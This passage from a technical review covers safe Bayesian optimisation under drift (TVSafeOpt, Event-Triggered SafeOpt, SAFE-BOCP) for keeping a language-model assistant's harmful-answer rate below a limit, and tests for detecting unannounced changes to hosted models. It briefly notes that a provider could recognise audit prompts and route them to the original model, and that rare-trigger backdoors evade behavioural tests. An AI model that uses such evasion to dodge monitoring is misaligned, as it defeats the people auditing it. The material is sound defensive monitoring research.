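Li and colleagues keep SafeOpt's safe set but let every proof of safety expire. The user supplies a slope limit $L_x$ for the settings, as in SafeOpt, and a change bound $L(t)$ for every round. Each round then has four steps:

1. Widen the previous confidence interval for each configuration by $L(t-1)$ on both sides.
2. Compute a new interval from a Gaussian process with a kernel over settings and time, and keep only the overlap of the two.
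3. Rebuild the safe set. A configuration $x'$ qualifies if some member $x$ of the previous safe set satisfies
$$\underline{g}_t(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') - L(t) \ge 0.$$
4. Test the most uncertain configuration among the potential maximisers and expanders, as SafeOpt does.

Suppose the interval for temperature 0.5 was 2.0 to 4.5 points in the last round, and the change bound is 0.1. Widening the interval by 0.1 at each end gives 1.9 to 4.6. If the new interval from the Gaussian process is 1.5 to 4.2, the overlap is 1.9 to 4.2. With a slope limit of 10 points per unit, every temperature within 0.18 qualifies, compared with 0.20 if nothing could change.

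SafeOpt would keep the lower bound of 2.0 points forever. In TVSafeOpt, the bound falls by 0.1 points in every round without new supporting evidence, so the configuration leaves the safe set after 20 rounds. In the earlier example of gradual drift, SafeOpt's stored lower bound of 0.9 points would, with widening, no longer certify the configuration as safe from around round 23, before the configuration becomes infeasible in round 31.

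The safe set can therefore shrink or even become empty, either because no configuration is feasible any more or because the evidence is too weak to prove that one is. If the set is empty, TVSafeOpt stops, but the company would still have to decide what to run. The obvious choice is the filter that refuses everything.

### The safety theorem

The theorem drops SafeOpt's condition that the safety value is fixed over time. Instead, the user must supply a correct change bound $L(t)$ for every round, and the norm bound $B$ applies to the safety value as a function of settings and time together. The starting configuration must be feasible only in the first round. SafeOpt's other conditions stay the same.

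If $\beta_t$ is calculated with SafeOpt's formula, but with the information gain for the kernel over settings and time, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every configuration in the safe set is feasible in every round. This is the every-trial guarantee, and it holds even if the system changes throughout the search.

The proof goes round by round. If the true safety value was inside last round's interval, it is inside the widened one now, because it can't have moved by more than the change bound. It is also inside the new interval from the Gaussian process, with high probability for all rounds at once, so it lies in the overlap. For a configuration $x'$ that qualifies because of $x$, this gives

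$$g_t(x') \;\ge\; g_t(x)-L_x\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; \underline{g}_t(x)-L_x\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; L(t).$$

A value of zero would be enough for the trial itself. The extra $L(t)$ keeps the configuration feasible for one more round, which is useful if the company leaves it running while analysing the results.

Li and colleagues assume in their statement that the starting configurations have a positive safety value, but the algorithm and the proof use a value of at least $L(0)$. After one widening, that lower bound is zero, and the starting configuration stays in the safe set only if measurements establish a margin of at least $L(1)$. With the earlier prior and $B=2$, one test with no harmful answers in 400 is not enough, because the model's lower bound is still slightly below zero. The company would have to run several tests before the search begins, or specify in the algorithm that the refuse-everything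 filter keeps a safety value of 5 points in every round.

### What a change bound costs

A configuration needs a proven safety value of at least $L(t)$ to stay in the safe set, so a larger change bound excludes more configurations. It also makes each proof expire sooner. The table shows both effects for the assistant, along with the temperature range that a configuration with a proven rate of at most 0.5% would certify, at a slope limit of 10 points per unit:

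| Change bound (points per round) | Highest proven harmful-answer rate allowed | Further rounds for which a proof of 0.5% lasts | Temperatures certified on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4% | 3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 0.05 |

A bound of 0.1 points requires only a small safety margin. If an update could raise the rate by 4 points, the company could use only configurations with a proven rate of 1% or less, and it would need a new proof in every round. If it splits a 5% risk over 30 rounds, each proof takes 637 prompts without a harmful answer. A configuration with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 4% of the time. The configurations that pass are probably those with very strict filters, which also refuse many harmless requests.

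The bound can differ between rounds, which helps if the company controls when updates happen. If it kept the model version fixed except for a planned upgrade before round 20, it could set $L(t)$ to 4 points for the upgrade and 0.1 points for all other rounds. It would then need the very cautious configurations only around the upgrade, and could relax the filter again as new tests came in.

The main difficulty is finding a value for $L(t)$. If the company tested one configuration in all 30 rounds, it could estimate the average trend with a standard error of about 0.02 points a round, so it would notice a steady rise of 0.1 points a round. But $L(t)$ has to cover the largest change at any configuration in any future round, and past data can't establish such a bound. The model generations that Ford and colleagues compared might suggest a bound of 1 point, but the next update could exceed it.

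### Why a smooth time kernel can't handle a jump

The change bound isn't the only assumption that limits the speed of change, because the norm bound $B$ does so too. Cai and Scarlett point out that a function's value at any point can't exceed its norm when the kernel's variance is 1. Applying the same inequality to the difference between two successive rounds gives

$$|g_{t+1}(x)-g_t(x)| \;\le\; B\,\tau\sqrt{2(1-r)},$$

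where $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation and $r$ is the correlation that the time kernel assigns to successive rounds. Li and colleagues use a squared-exponential time kernel, the same bell-shaped formula as the kernel for settings introduced earlier. If its lengthscale is $\ell$ rounds, the right-hand side is approximately $B\tau/\ell$. With $B=2$, $\tau=3$ points and $\ell=15$ rounds, the safety value can change by at most 0.4 points a round. A company that makes these assumptions has already ruled out a jump of 4 points, even if it sets $L(t)$ to 4.

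To allow for a single 4-point jump, $B$ has to be at least $4 \times 15/3 = 20$. At a lengthscale of 80 rounds, the longest that Li and colleagues use, it has to be at least 107. These minimums are based on only two successive rounds. If the safety value is +2 points for two rounds and then −2 for two rounds, the norm is above 2,300 at a lengthscale of 15. The norm is so large because the squared-exponential kernel describes extremely smooth functions, and a function that stays level, drops suddenly and stays level again is far from smooth in this sense.

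A norm bound of 20 makes it impossible to prove anything in the running example. With one test of 400 prompts a round and a lengthscale of 15, the model's standard deviation for the coming round is at least about 0.58 points. Since $\beta_t$ is always greater than $B$, the margin is at least $20 \times 0.58$, or about 12 points, but no safety value can exceed 5. The table above is therefore optimistic about the 4-point case, because it includes only the effect of the change bound. A rougher time kernel, such as the one used by Bogunovic and colleagues, would give a jump a much smaller norm, but its predictions become uncertain faster. If the company knows the date of an update, it makes more sense to start a new model on that day than to fit one smooth function across the jump.

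### Finding a good configuration

Li and colleagues prove that TVSafeOpt finds a near-optimal configuration only if the objective and the constraints stop changing for long enough. Even then, the configuration is near-optimal only among those the search can reach when each step requires an extra margin equal to the sum of all the change bounds. With a bound of 0.1 points a round, this margin is 3 points over 30 rounds. For an accuracy of 0.5 points, the result then covers only steps from configurations with safety values of at least 3.5, which means harmful-answer rates of at most 1.5%. A change bound that has little effect in a single round can thus greatly weaken the optimality result over a whole search.

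The number of rounds that the theorem requires may also not exist, a problem that the safety theorem doesn't have. That number is the smallest $k$ for which $k/(\beta_k^2\gamma_k)$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy and $\gamma_k$ the maximum information gain. For a squared-exponential time kernel, Bardou and Thiran show that $\gamma_k$ grows at least in proportion to $k$, because each round brings some change that earlier data couldn't predict. The ratio $k/\gamma_k$ therefore stays bounded while $\beta_k$ grows, so for a small enough $\epsilon$ no number of rounds satisfies the condition. The model still allows for change after the system has stopped changing, so its uncertainty never shrinks to zero.

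### What the experiments tested

Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt on two simulated problems. One was the moving disc described earlier. The other was a gas station with three compressors that share the flow. The algorithm chose the flow through each compressor, from 216,000 combinations, to use as little power as possible. It had to satisfy seven constraints while demand, pressure conditions and wear changed from day to day. These are the differences from SafeOpt, averaged over five runs of the first problem and ten of the second:

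| Measure | Moving disc | Compressors |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible configurations in the safe set | −99.99% | −70.4% |
| Share of the feasible region covered | −21.0% | −39.3% |
| Cumulative regret | −66.9% | +42.1% |

On the moving disc, TVSafeOpt was safer and closer to the best configuration. In the compressor study, it was safer but performed worse. In an earlier preprint, Li and colleagues reported 73.9% fewer infeasible configurations, 40.0% less coverage and 74.9% more regret for the compressors. The published averages come from runs with different starting configurations, and the large change in the regret figure suggests that the starting point matters a lot.

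The first row counts all infeasible configurations in the safe set, whether or not the algorithm tried them. In the compressor study, TVSafeOpt's safe set still contained about 30% as many as SafeOpt's. The theorem allows none, except with probability $\delta$, so its assumptions probably didn't hold in these runs.

The experiments also seem to have used a different version of the algorithm. Because the slope limit and the change bound are hard to estimate, Li and colleagues describe a version without them in an appendix. In that version, a configuration joins the safe set when its own lower bound is at least zero, with no deduction for distance or future change. In their submission checklist, they call such modifications "necessary for practical implementation". They don't state which version they ran, but they list the kernel lengthscales and give no values of $L_x$ or $L(t)$, which suggests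 they used the simplified one.

The simplified version could still be safe in theory. If $\beta_t$ is valid, the lower bound from the Gaussian process holds for every configuration in every round, which is enough for the safe set to be valid. But the guarantee depends entirely on the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody can derive this bound from typical engineering knowledge, and the paper gives no value for it or for $\beta_t$ in its experiments. The results are therefore evidence that a kernel over time keeps the safe set more accurate when the system drifts. The experiments don't test the widening step or show that an engineer could supply a correct change bound.

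### Measuring the cause of change

A company can avoid bounding a change if it can measure the cause, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call a context. In the contextual version of SafeOpt-MC, the Gaussian process models the safety value as a function of the settings and the context, and the algorithm computes a separate safe set for the current context. A sudden change in the context doesn't require a jump in the function, so the function's norm can stay small.

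*Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (2019) applies this idea to a heating controller, with temperature as the context. The safe set changed with the temperature, so a controller tuned only at +5°C could explore unsafe settings in other weather.

For the assistant, the share of harmful requests is a promising context. In the earlier example, doubling this share raised the overall rate from 3% to 6%, so a company relying on a change bound alone would need a bound of at least 3 percentage points. If the company measures the share before each trial, it can calculate this effect, and the bound only has to cover changes in how the assistant responds to harmful requests. If 10% of requests are harmful and the assistant gives a harmful answer to 31% of those instead of 30%, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

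The method has two requirements that TVSafeOpt doesn't. The first is a safe starting configuration for every context, whereas TVSafeOpt needs one only for the first round. If a new context leaves the safe set empty, Berkenkamp and colleagues have the algorithm stop and ask an expert. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (2023) instead modifies SafeOpt to choose the option with the smallest estimated violation, which keeps the system running but gives up the guarantee. For the assistant, the refuse-everything filter would be a safe starting configuration in every context.

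The second requirement concerns performance. To find the best configuration for a context, the algorithm has to encounter that context repeatedly. This is realistic for the share of harmful requests, which may return to similar levels from week to week, but not for time, which never repeats, or for model versions that the provider replaces permanently. A version number is also a poor context because data from the old version can't prove anything about the new one unless the company knows how similar they are.

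Sometimes the context has to be inferred from the system's behaviour. In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024), SafeOpt without contexts had 55 failures in 1,000 iterations. There were no failures when the algorithm ran an identification experiment before every trial, but this doubled the experiment time. The company could similarly send a fixed set of prompts before each trial to check which version of the model is answering. This would use part of its testing budget, and would only help if the company could recognise the version and already had a safe configuration for it.

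If nobody can measure the cause of a change, time can serve as a substitute. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses this approach for a group of controllers that can each see only their neighbours' settings. Each controller treats the influence of all the others as a change over time, and its Gaussian process predicts that influence one step ahead. The prediction is useful when the hidden influence changes smoothly, but past readings contain no trend that would predict the jump caused by an unannounced model update.

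## Can the optimiser detect a change and return to a safe fallback?

If a company can't bound how fast its assistant changes, it can watch for changes and start again whenever it finds one. Holzapfel and colleagues built this idea into Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), which they tested on small drones. ETSO doesn't need a bound on the rate of change, but it can respond to a change only after a trial has run on the changed system.

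### How Event-Triggered SafeOpt works

ETSO repeats four steps:

1. Run the fallback configuration and start a new Gaussian process from its reading.
2. Explore with SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds, then keep running the safe configuration with the best predicted value.
3. After every round, compare the reading with the model's prediction for that configuration.
4. If the gap exceeds a threshold, discard all data except the latest reading and return to step 1.

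Applied to the safety value, the trigger fires when

$$|z_t-\mu_{t-1}(x_t)| > \sqrt{\rho_k}\,\big(\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)+s\big), \qquad \rho_k = 2\ln\frac{\pi^2k^2}{3\delta}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of rounds since the last reset, $\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ is the model's uncertainty about the configuration and $s$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The formula for $\rho_k$ spreads $\delta$ over the rounds in a standard way. The threshold rises slowly with $k$ because each round adds a chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the Gaussian process describes the function correctly, the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most $\delta$.

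Given the four conditions of Holzapfel and colleagues listed earlier, the safety proof is short. The system is fixed between changes, which are some minimum time apart, so SafeOpt's theorem applies. The proof assumes that when a relevant change occurs, the trial in progress stays safe and the trigger fires. ETSO then runs the always-safe fallback, and SafeOpt's theorem applies again from there.

This proof does not use the threshold formula, because the formula limits false alarms and the proof needs a limit on missed changes, which Holzapfel and colleagues assume. The failure probability in SafeOpt's theorem also applies again after each reset, so with $\delta = 5\%$ and three changes, the total failure probability could reach 20%.

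### The drone experiments

Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four settings of a position controller and used the manufacturer's settings as the fallback. The simulations ran for 60 rounds, 15 of them for exploration. Battery life limited the real flights to 16 or 20 rounds.

When the drone had to fly an hourglass shape instead of a figure of eight, its performance hardly changed. ETSO didn't reset, and did about as well as ordinary SafeOpt. When the new path included changes of altitude, ETSO reset and then found better settings than SafeOpt. In the simulation described earlier, where SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs if it kept exploring, ETSO never crashed. It also didn't crash in ten runs on the real drone, where both versions of SafeOpt crashed twice.

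The real-drone result is weak evidence, because a method that crashes in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten runs without a crash about 6% of the time. More importantly, every change came after the exploration phase, when ETSO was repeating a controller it had already measured. The experiments don't show what happens if the system changes during exploration, when the threshold is higher.

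ETSO also recalculated the safety limit after each reset, allowing controllers to score roughly 23% worse than the fallback. The limit therefore loosens if a change makes the fallback itself worse. A company with a fixed limit of 5% couldn't loosen it this way.

### Changes that pass unnoticed

The running example supports Li and colleagues' warning that the trigger may miss changes. Suppose the company has tested one configuration for ten rounds since the last reset, with a harmful-answer rate of 3%, and sets $\delta = 0.1$. With 400 prompts, $s$ is 0.85 points and $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ is about 4.0, so the noise term is 3.4 points. The model's remaining uncertainty adds 1.1 points.

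If an update then doubles the rate to 6%, the expected gap is 3 percentage points. A measured rate above 7.5% would trigger a reset, but that happens only about 9% of the time. If the company misses the change, the new reading joins the old data and pulls the prediction towards the new rate. By the fifth round after the update, the chance of an alarm has fallen to about 3%.

Gradual drift is even harder to detect. In the earlier example, the prediction is only 1.55 points too low when the configuration becomes infeasible, but the detection threshold by then is more than 4.5 points.

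Exploration makes the blind zone much wider, because SafeOpt tends to select uncertain configurations. For example, a configuration with a predicted rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points just qualifies as safe with the common choice of $\beta = 2$. Ten rounds after a reset, its measured rate would have to exceed 11.5% to fire the trigger.

Holzapfel and colleagues ran their experiments with a lower threshold, $\sqrt{\rho_k}\,(\tfrac34\sigma+\tfrac14 s)$, because the original could miss changes in later rounds. In the ten-round example, the lower threshold is 1.7 points. It detects the rise to 6% immediately nearly nine times in ten, but would also give a false alarm in about 6% of rounds with no change. Each false alarm sends users back to the fallback and restarts exploration.

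### Re-testing a reference configuration

ETSO's trigger checks each reading separately, so several readings that are all slightly too high may never set it off. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a change-point problem, in which the aim is to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms. CUSUM, a classic method for this that E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence across rounds.

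Suppose the company re-tests one reference configuration on $n$ fresh prompts every round. Let $h_t$ be the number of harmful answers, $p_0$ the normal rate and $p_1$ the rate that it wants to detect. CUSUM starts at $W_0=0$ and updates

$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + h_t\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-h_t)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right).$$

With $p_0=3\%$, $p_1=6\%$ and 400 prompts, a typical round before the change has 12 harmful answers and contributes −3.9. A typical round after it has 24 and contributes +4.8. An alarm level of $\ln(30/0.1)=5.7$ keeps the chance of any false alarm over 30 rounds at or below 10%. For a rise from 3% to 6% after ten rounds on the same configuration, the rules compare as follows:

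| Rule | Alarm in the first round | Alarm within three rounds | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSO, original threshold | 9% | 18% | At most 10% over the whole search |
| ETSO, threshold used in the experiments | 88% | Over 99% | About 6% per round |
| CUSUM | 37% | 94% | At most 10% over 30 rounds |

CUSUM has an advantage in this comparison because the company gave it the exact rates before and after the change. However, it needs the same configuration in every round, so during exploration the company would have to test the reference configuration alongside each new one, which would double the number of prompts.

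The reference configuration must have a harmful-answer rate that can change. The refuse-everything filter is unsuitable because it would give zero harmful answers before and after any update. A single reference would also miss a change that affects only other temperatures or filter settings, so two or three widely spaced references would be safer.

Whether to reuse prompts depends on which change the company wants to detect. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. The permanent set makes two model versions easier to compare, while fresh prompts from current traffic can show that users are asking for different things. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that two runs of an unchanged model may give different results. The company should therefore measure how much results vary between such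 runs before it sets an alarm level.

### A test that bets against stability

A company may not know in advance which harmful-answer rate to look for. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a betting test for this case. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the old and new models behave differently. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check after every answer and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without raising the false-alarm risk above 5%.

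A simple bet on harmful answers compares the two versions on the same prompt. It multiplies the wealth by 1.35 if only the new answer is harmful, by 0.65 if only the old one is, and by 1 otherwise. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 3% to 6% and the two versions fail independently, the wealth takes about 560 prompts on average to reach 20. These multipliers are the best fixed bet for those rates. Richter and colleagues instead train a small neural network on earlier answers to choose the bets, so they don't need to know the rates.

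They tested this on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. The company can also set a tolerance so that small shifts don't count as changes.

To use the test on a hosted model, the company must collect the old version's answers before the update, since it may not be able to query that version afterwards. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase.

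### Testing whether a provider has altered the model

If the company only needs to know whether a hosted model has changed, it can skip the harm scores and compare the model's outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers by counting the positions at which they match. With 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models, compared with about two expected by chance.

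A change is harder to detect when the provider applies it to only part of its traffic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), this kind of test lost most of its power when the provider mixed answers from two models. Differences in the software that runs a model also produced misleading results.

The log-probability test from the monitoring study by Chauvin and colleagues needs only one token (a word or part of a word) per request. Because the probabilities fluctuate randomly, it needs several requests before and after a suspected change. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

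*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs only the model's output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, repeated requests with such a prompt sometimes return one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one of the two tokens appears. The researchers find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then later send each one three more times to check for a change.

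Three requests are too few for a reliable verdict from one prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree 25% of the time even though nothing has changed. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is only 0.1%.

The comparison below uses AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | Answers per check | Accuracy | Reported cost |
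|---|---|---|---|
| Matching full answers | About 250 | 77.4% detection at 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probabilities | 10 single tokens on each side | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Border inputs | 15 single tokens | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The two AUC figures come from different sets of models, so the gap between them means little. On the benchmark used for the log-probability test, matching full answers had an AUC of only 0.67, probably because many of the alterations were much smaller than those Gao and colleagues had tried.

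Border inputs also worked on live services. Over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the endpoints were different and eight changes is a small sample. To avoid false alarms, they counted only shifts that persisted at least four days. A company about to run a live trial can't wait that long, but it could send more requests straight away instead.

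After a change, the old border inputs may no longer be tied, so the company has to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using a fixed set of ordinary prompts for all models, and adds up evidence with a betting method similar to that of Richter and colleagues. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises another problem, that a dishonest provider could recognise specially built prompts and send them to the original model.

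These tests can run before a trial, whereas ETSO needs the result of a trial to detect a change. If the company checks the model just before it exposes users to a new configuration, the trial only has to survive changes after the check. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that systems that can't safely survive such a change should use methods that prevent a crash during the trial. The company could similarly grade live answers as they go out and switch to the fallback as soon as too many are harmful.

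A positive test doesn't show whether the model has become less safe. The sensible response is to run the fallback, re-test the reference configuration, and discard the old safety data if that configuration's rate has changed or the evidence is unclear. If the judge is a hosted model, the company should test it in the same way. These tests can't detect changes in what users ask or in the documents the assistant searches.

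### What can serve as a fallback?

A drone manufacturer can design a controller that is slow but stable under many conditions. For a language model, there are three main candidates.

Saved weights from an earlier version are a good fallback if the company runs the model itself and its own fine-tuning caused the problem. Reloading them restores the old model exactly. But they may not help if users have started sending more harmful requests, because the old model could be infeasible on the new traffic too.

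A company that rents its model can't store the weights, and an old version's name may stop referring to that version. In January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, as Chauvin and colleagues confirmed from its public changelog. A company that had named the old model as its fallback would have received answers from a model it had never tested.

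A stricter filter can be used with any model, but it keeps the harmful-answer rate within 5% only if the unfiltered rate is low enough. If the filter catches 80% of harmful answers, the unfiltered rate can be at most 25%. If the new model words its harmful answers differently and the catch rate falls to 60%, the unfiltered rate can be at most 12.5%. The company should therefore re-measure the catch rate after every update.

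A filter that relies on a language model can also fail by giving no verdict. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid safety scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens. If the software treats a missing score as harmless, every answer gets through. The paper recommends treating empty responses as failures.

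The fallback in the earlier examples, refusing every request, is the closest equivalent to the drone's backup controller. It isn't safe if a refusal can itself do harm, for example when someone asks what to do about an overdose. A fixed message with emergency contacts would reduce that risk, but the harmful-answer rate wouldn't show whether the message was enough.

Refusing everything also provides no information about the changed model, because the reading is the same every time. When ETSO runs the drone's backup controller, by contrast, the reading shows how the changed drone flies. ETSO also assumes that configurations close to the fallback are safe, and the company would have to justify that assumption for a slightly relaxed filter. If exploration takes 15 rounds and the system changes every 20 rounds, users get the tuned assistant only a quarter of the time.

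Unlike the drone's operators, however, the company can test the new model in isolation while users receive refusals, and look for a strict filter setting that is safe enough to restart the live search.

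## Can the long-run rate of violations be limited without a model of the change?

A company that can tolerate a few infeasible rounds needs neither a change bound nor a detector. The simple schedule described earlier limits violations under any change, but it gives users refusals in 27 of 30 rounds even if nothing goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, that forces a return to the starting configurations only after violations. It builds on online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows prediction intervals according to how often they have been wrong.

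### How the margin adjusts

SAFE-BOCP chooses trials as SafeOpt does, but it sets the multiplier $\beta_t$ from the record of violations instead of from a norm bound. Suppose for now that the company learns after each round whether the trial was feasible. Let $v_t$ be 1 if the trial in round $t$ was infeasible and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps a running total $D_t$, the excess, and updates it by

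$$D_{t+1} = D_t + \theta\,(v_t - \alpha_{\mathrm{int}}),$$

where $\theta$ is a step size and $\alpha_{\mathrm{int}}$ is an internal target below the limit $\alpha$. The multiplier is then

$$\beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\min(\max(D_t,0),1)}{2}\right).$$

A violation therefore widens the confidence intervals, and a safe round narrows them until $\beta$ reaches zero. Once the excess reaches 1, $\beta$ is infinite, so the safe set contains only the starting configurations and the optimiser has to run one of them.

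The internal target depends on the number of rounds $T$ and the starting value $D_1$:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{int}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-D_1}{\theta}\right).$$

With 100 rounds, a limit of 10%, a step size of 2 and a start at zero, this gives $(10-1-0.5)/99$, or about 8.6%. Each violation adds 1.83 to the excess, and each safe round subtracts 0.17. If the first trial is infeasible and all later ones are feasible, the margin develops like this:

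| Round | Excess | Multiplier $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.83 | Infinite |
| 6 | 1.14 | Infinite |
| 7 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 13 | −0.06 | 0 |

If the only starting configuration is the filter that refuses everything, users get refusals for five rounds, and then exploration resumes.

A multiplier of zero is very risky because the optimiser treats a configuration as safe if its predicted safety value is at least zero, which means at least a 50% probability of feasibility under the model. The company can begin more cautiously, without lowering the internal target, by starting the excess at 0.97. This gives a first multiplier of 2.2 and raises the target to 9.1%.

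### Why the limit survives drift

The proof is short. Adding up the updates over all $T$ rounds gives the number of infeasible trials,

$$N = \frac{D_{T+1}-D_1}{\theta} + T\alpha_{\mathrm{int}},$$

so an upper limit on the excess also limits the violations. Whenever the excess is 1 or more, the optimiser runs a starting configuration, which is feasible, and the excess falls. It can rise only from a value below 1, and by at most $\theta(1-\alpha_{\mathrm{int}})$ at a time. Hence $D_{T+1} < 1+\theta(1-\alpha_{\mathrm{int}})$. Substituting this and the formula for the internal target gives $N < T\alpha$, or fewer than 10 infeasible trials in the example.

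This argument doesn't use the kernel, the norm or the slope of the safety value. The safety value can also change between rounds, because $v_t$ records only whether the trial was feasible at the time. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed function, but the same proof works for a drifting one. Avery and colleagues also note that the method does not assume stationarity.

The result therefore holds under arbitrary drift if the starting configurations stay feasible in every round and the record of violations is correct. If the first condition fails, the method makes things worse. Suppose the starting configuration is a strict filter, and an update after round 20 raises its harmful-answer rate to 6%. Once the excess passes 1, the optimiser can run only this filter. Each round then adds another violation, so the excess keeps rising and the optimiser never switches to another configuration.

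The limit would also hold if the optimiser picked its trials at random whenever the excess was below 1. The Gaussian process affects only how helpful the trials are and how often the fallback is needed. A company could therefore drop old data from the model, or reset it after a suspected update, and the limit would still hold. But if an update left only the fallback feasible, the optimiser would have to run it in at least 91 of 100 rounds, whatever model it used.

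Short searches leave little room for violations. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any limit above zero, but the proof needs an internal target of at least zero. With a step size of 2 and a start at zero, this requires $T\alpha$ to be at least 1.5, so a search of 30 rounds can't have a limit below 5%. With a limit of 10%, those 30 rounds can contain at most two infeasible trials, and the first would lead to at most nine rounds of refusals. That is still much better than 27 rounds of refusals regardless of what happens.

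### What can still go wrong

The limit applies to the whole search and gives no protection in a particular round. If the company planned 100 rounds but stops after 20, as many as three of the 20 (15%) may have been infeasible.

A long safe period also makes the method slow to react. The excess has no lower limit, so after 50 safe rounds it stands at −8.6. If an update then makes most configurations infeasible, the optimiser may run six infeasible trials in a row before it returns to the fallback. Resetting any negative excess to zero would prevent this, and the proof would still hold. With a step size of 2, every violation would then trigger the fallback at once. The method reacts more slowly with a smaller step size. With $\theta=0.2$, it needs six consecutive violations to reach the fallback even when the excess starts at zero, and the internal target drops to 4.0%.

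The record doesn't reflect severity either, but the company could change that. The proof still holds if $v_t$ is any number from 0 to 1, as long as the fallback always scores zero. For example, $v_t$ could be the number of percentage points by which the harmful-answer rate exceeds 5%, divided by 95, the largest possible overshoot. With 100 rounds and $\alpha=2\%$, the average overshoot would then stay below 1.9 points. Avery and colleagues suggest, as future work, extending their method to losses other than the violation rate. They also warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

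The dependence on a correct record is harder to avoid. If 40% of infeasible rounds go unrecorded, a recorded violation rate of 10% means a true rate of about 17%. Missed violations also count as safe rounds, so they narrow the margin and make further violations more likely. If an update made the judge miss every violation, $\beta$ would settle at zero and the record would show no violations.

### Noisy readings

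With 400 prompts, the company can't be sure which rounds were infeasible, even with a perfect judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a second version that records a violation whenever the reading $z_t$ is below a positive threshold $\omega$. They choose the smallest $\omega$ for which the measurement error satisfies

$$\Pr(\eta_t \ge \omega) \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}.$$

An infeasible configuration has a negative safety value, so its reading can reach $\omega$ only if the error is at least $\omega$. If the errors are independent between rounds, every infeasible trial enters the record with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they all do, the true number of violations is at most the recorded number, which the earlier proof bounds. This long-run guarantee also holds under drift, as long as the error bound stays valid.

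The threshold has to be strict. For 30 rounds and $\delta=5\%$, the probability that an infeasible configuration goes unrecorded must be at most 0.17% in each round. Under the binomial distribution, the company must record a violation whenever it finds eight or more harmful answers in 400. A configuration with a true rate of 3% is comfortably feasible, but the company would record it as a violation about nine times in ten. Even at a true rate of 1%, this happens in 5% of rounds, so the chance of at least one false violation over 30 rounds is about 79%. Testing more prompts allows a much looser threshold. With 4,000 a round, the company could accept measured rates up to about 4%.

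Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate the error bound from samples of the noise when its distribution is unknown. They add a safety margin to the observed share of large errors, and the total must stay below the same 0.17%. The company would need more than 500,000 samples to be 95% confident in such a bound. In practice, it would do better to base the bound on the binomial distribution.

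### How SAFE-BOCP compared with SafeOpt

The first experiment used an artificial problem with one setting and exact safety readings. Zhang and colleagues gave both SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP a lengthscale three times too long. Across 1,000 runs of 50 rounds each, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a considerable part of the search. SAFE-BOCP had a limit of 30% and stayed within it throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible value by round 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by round 25.

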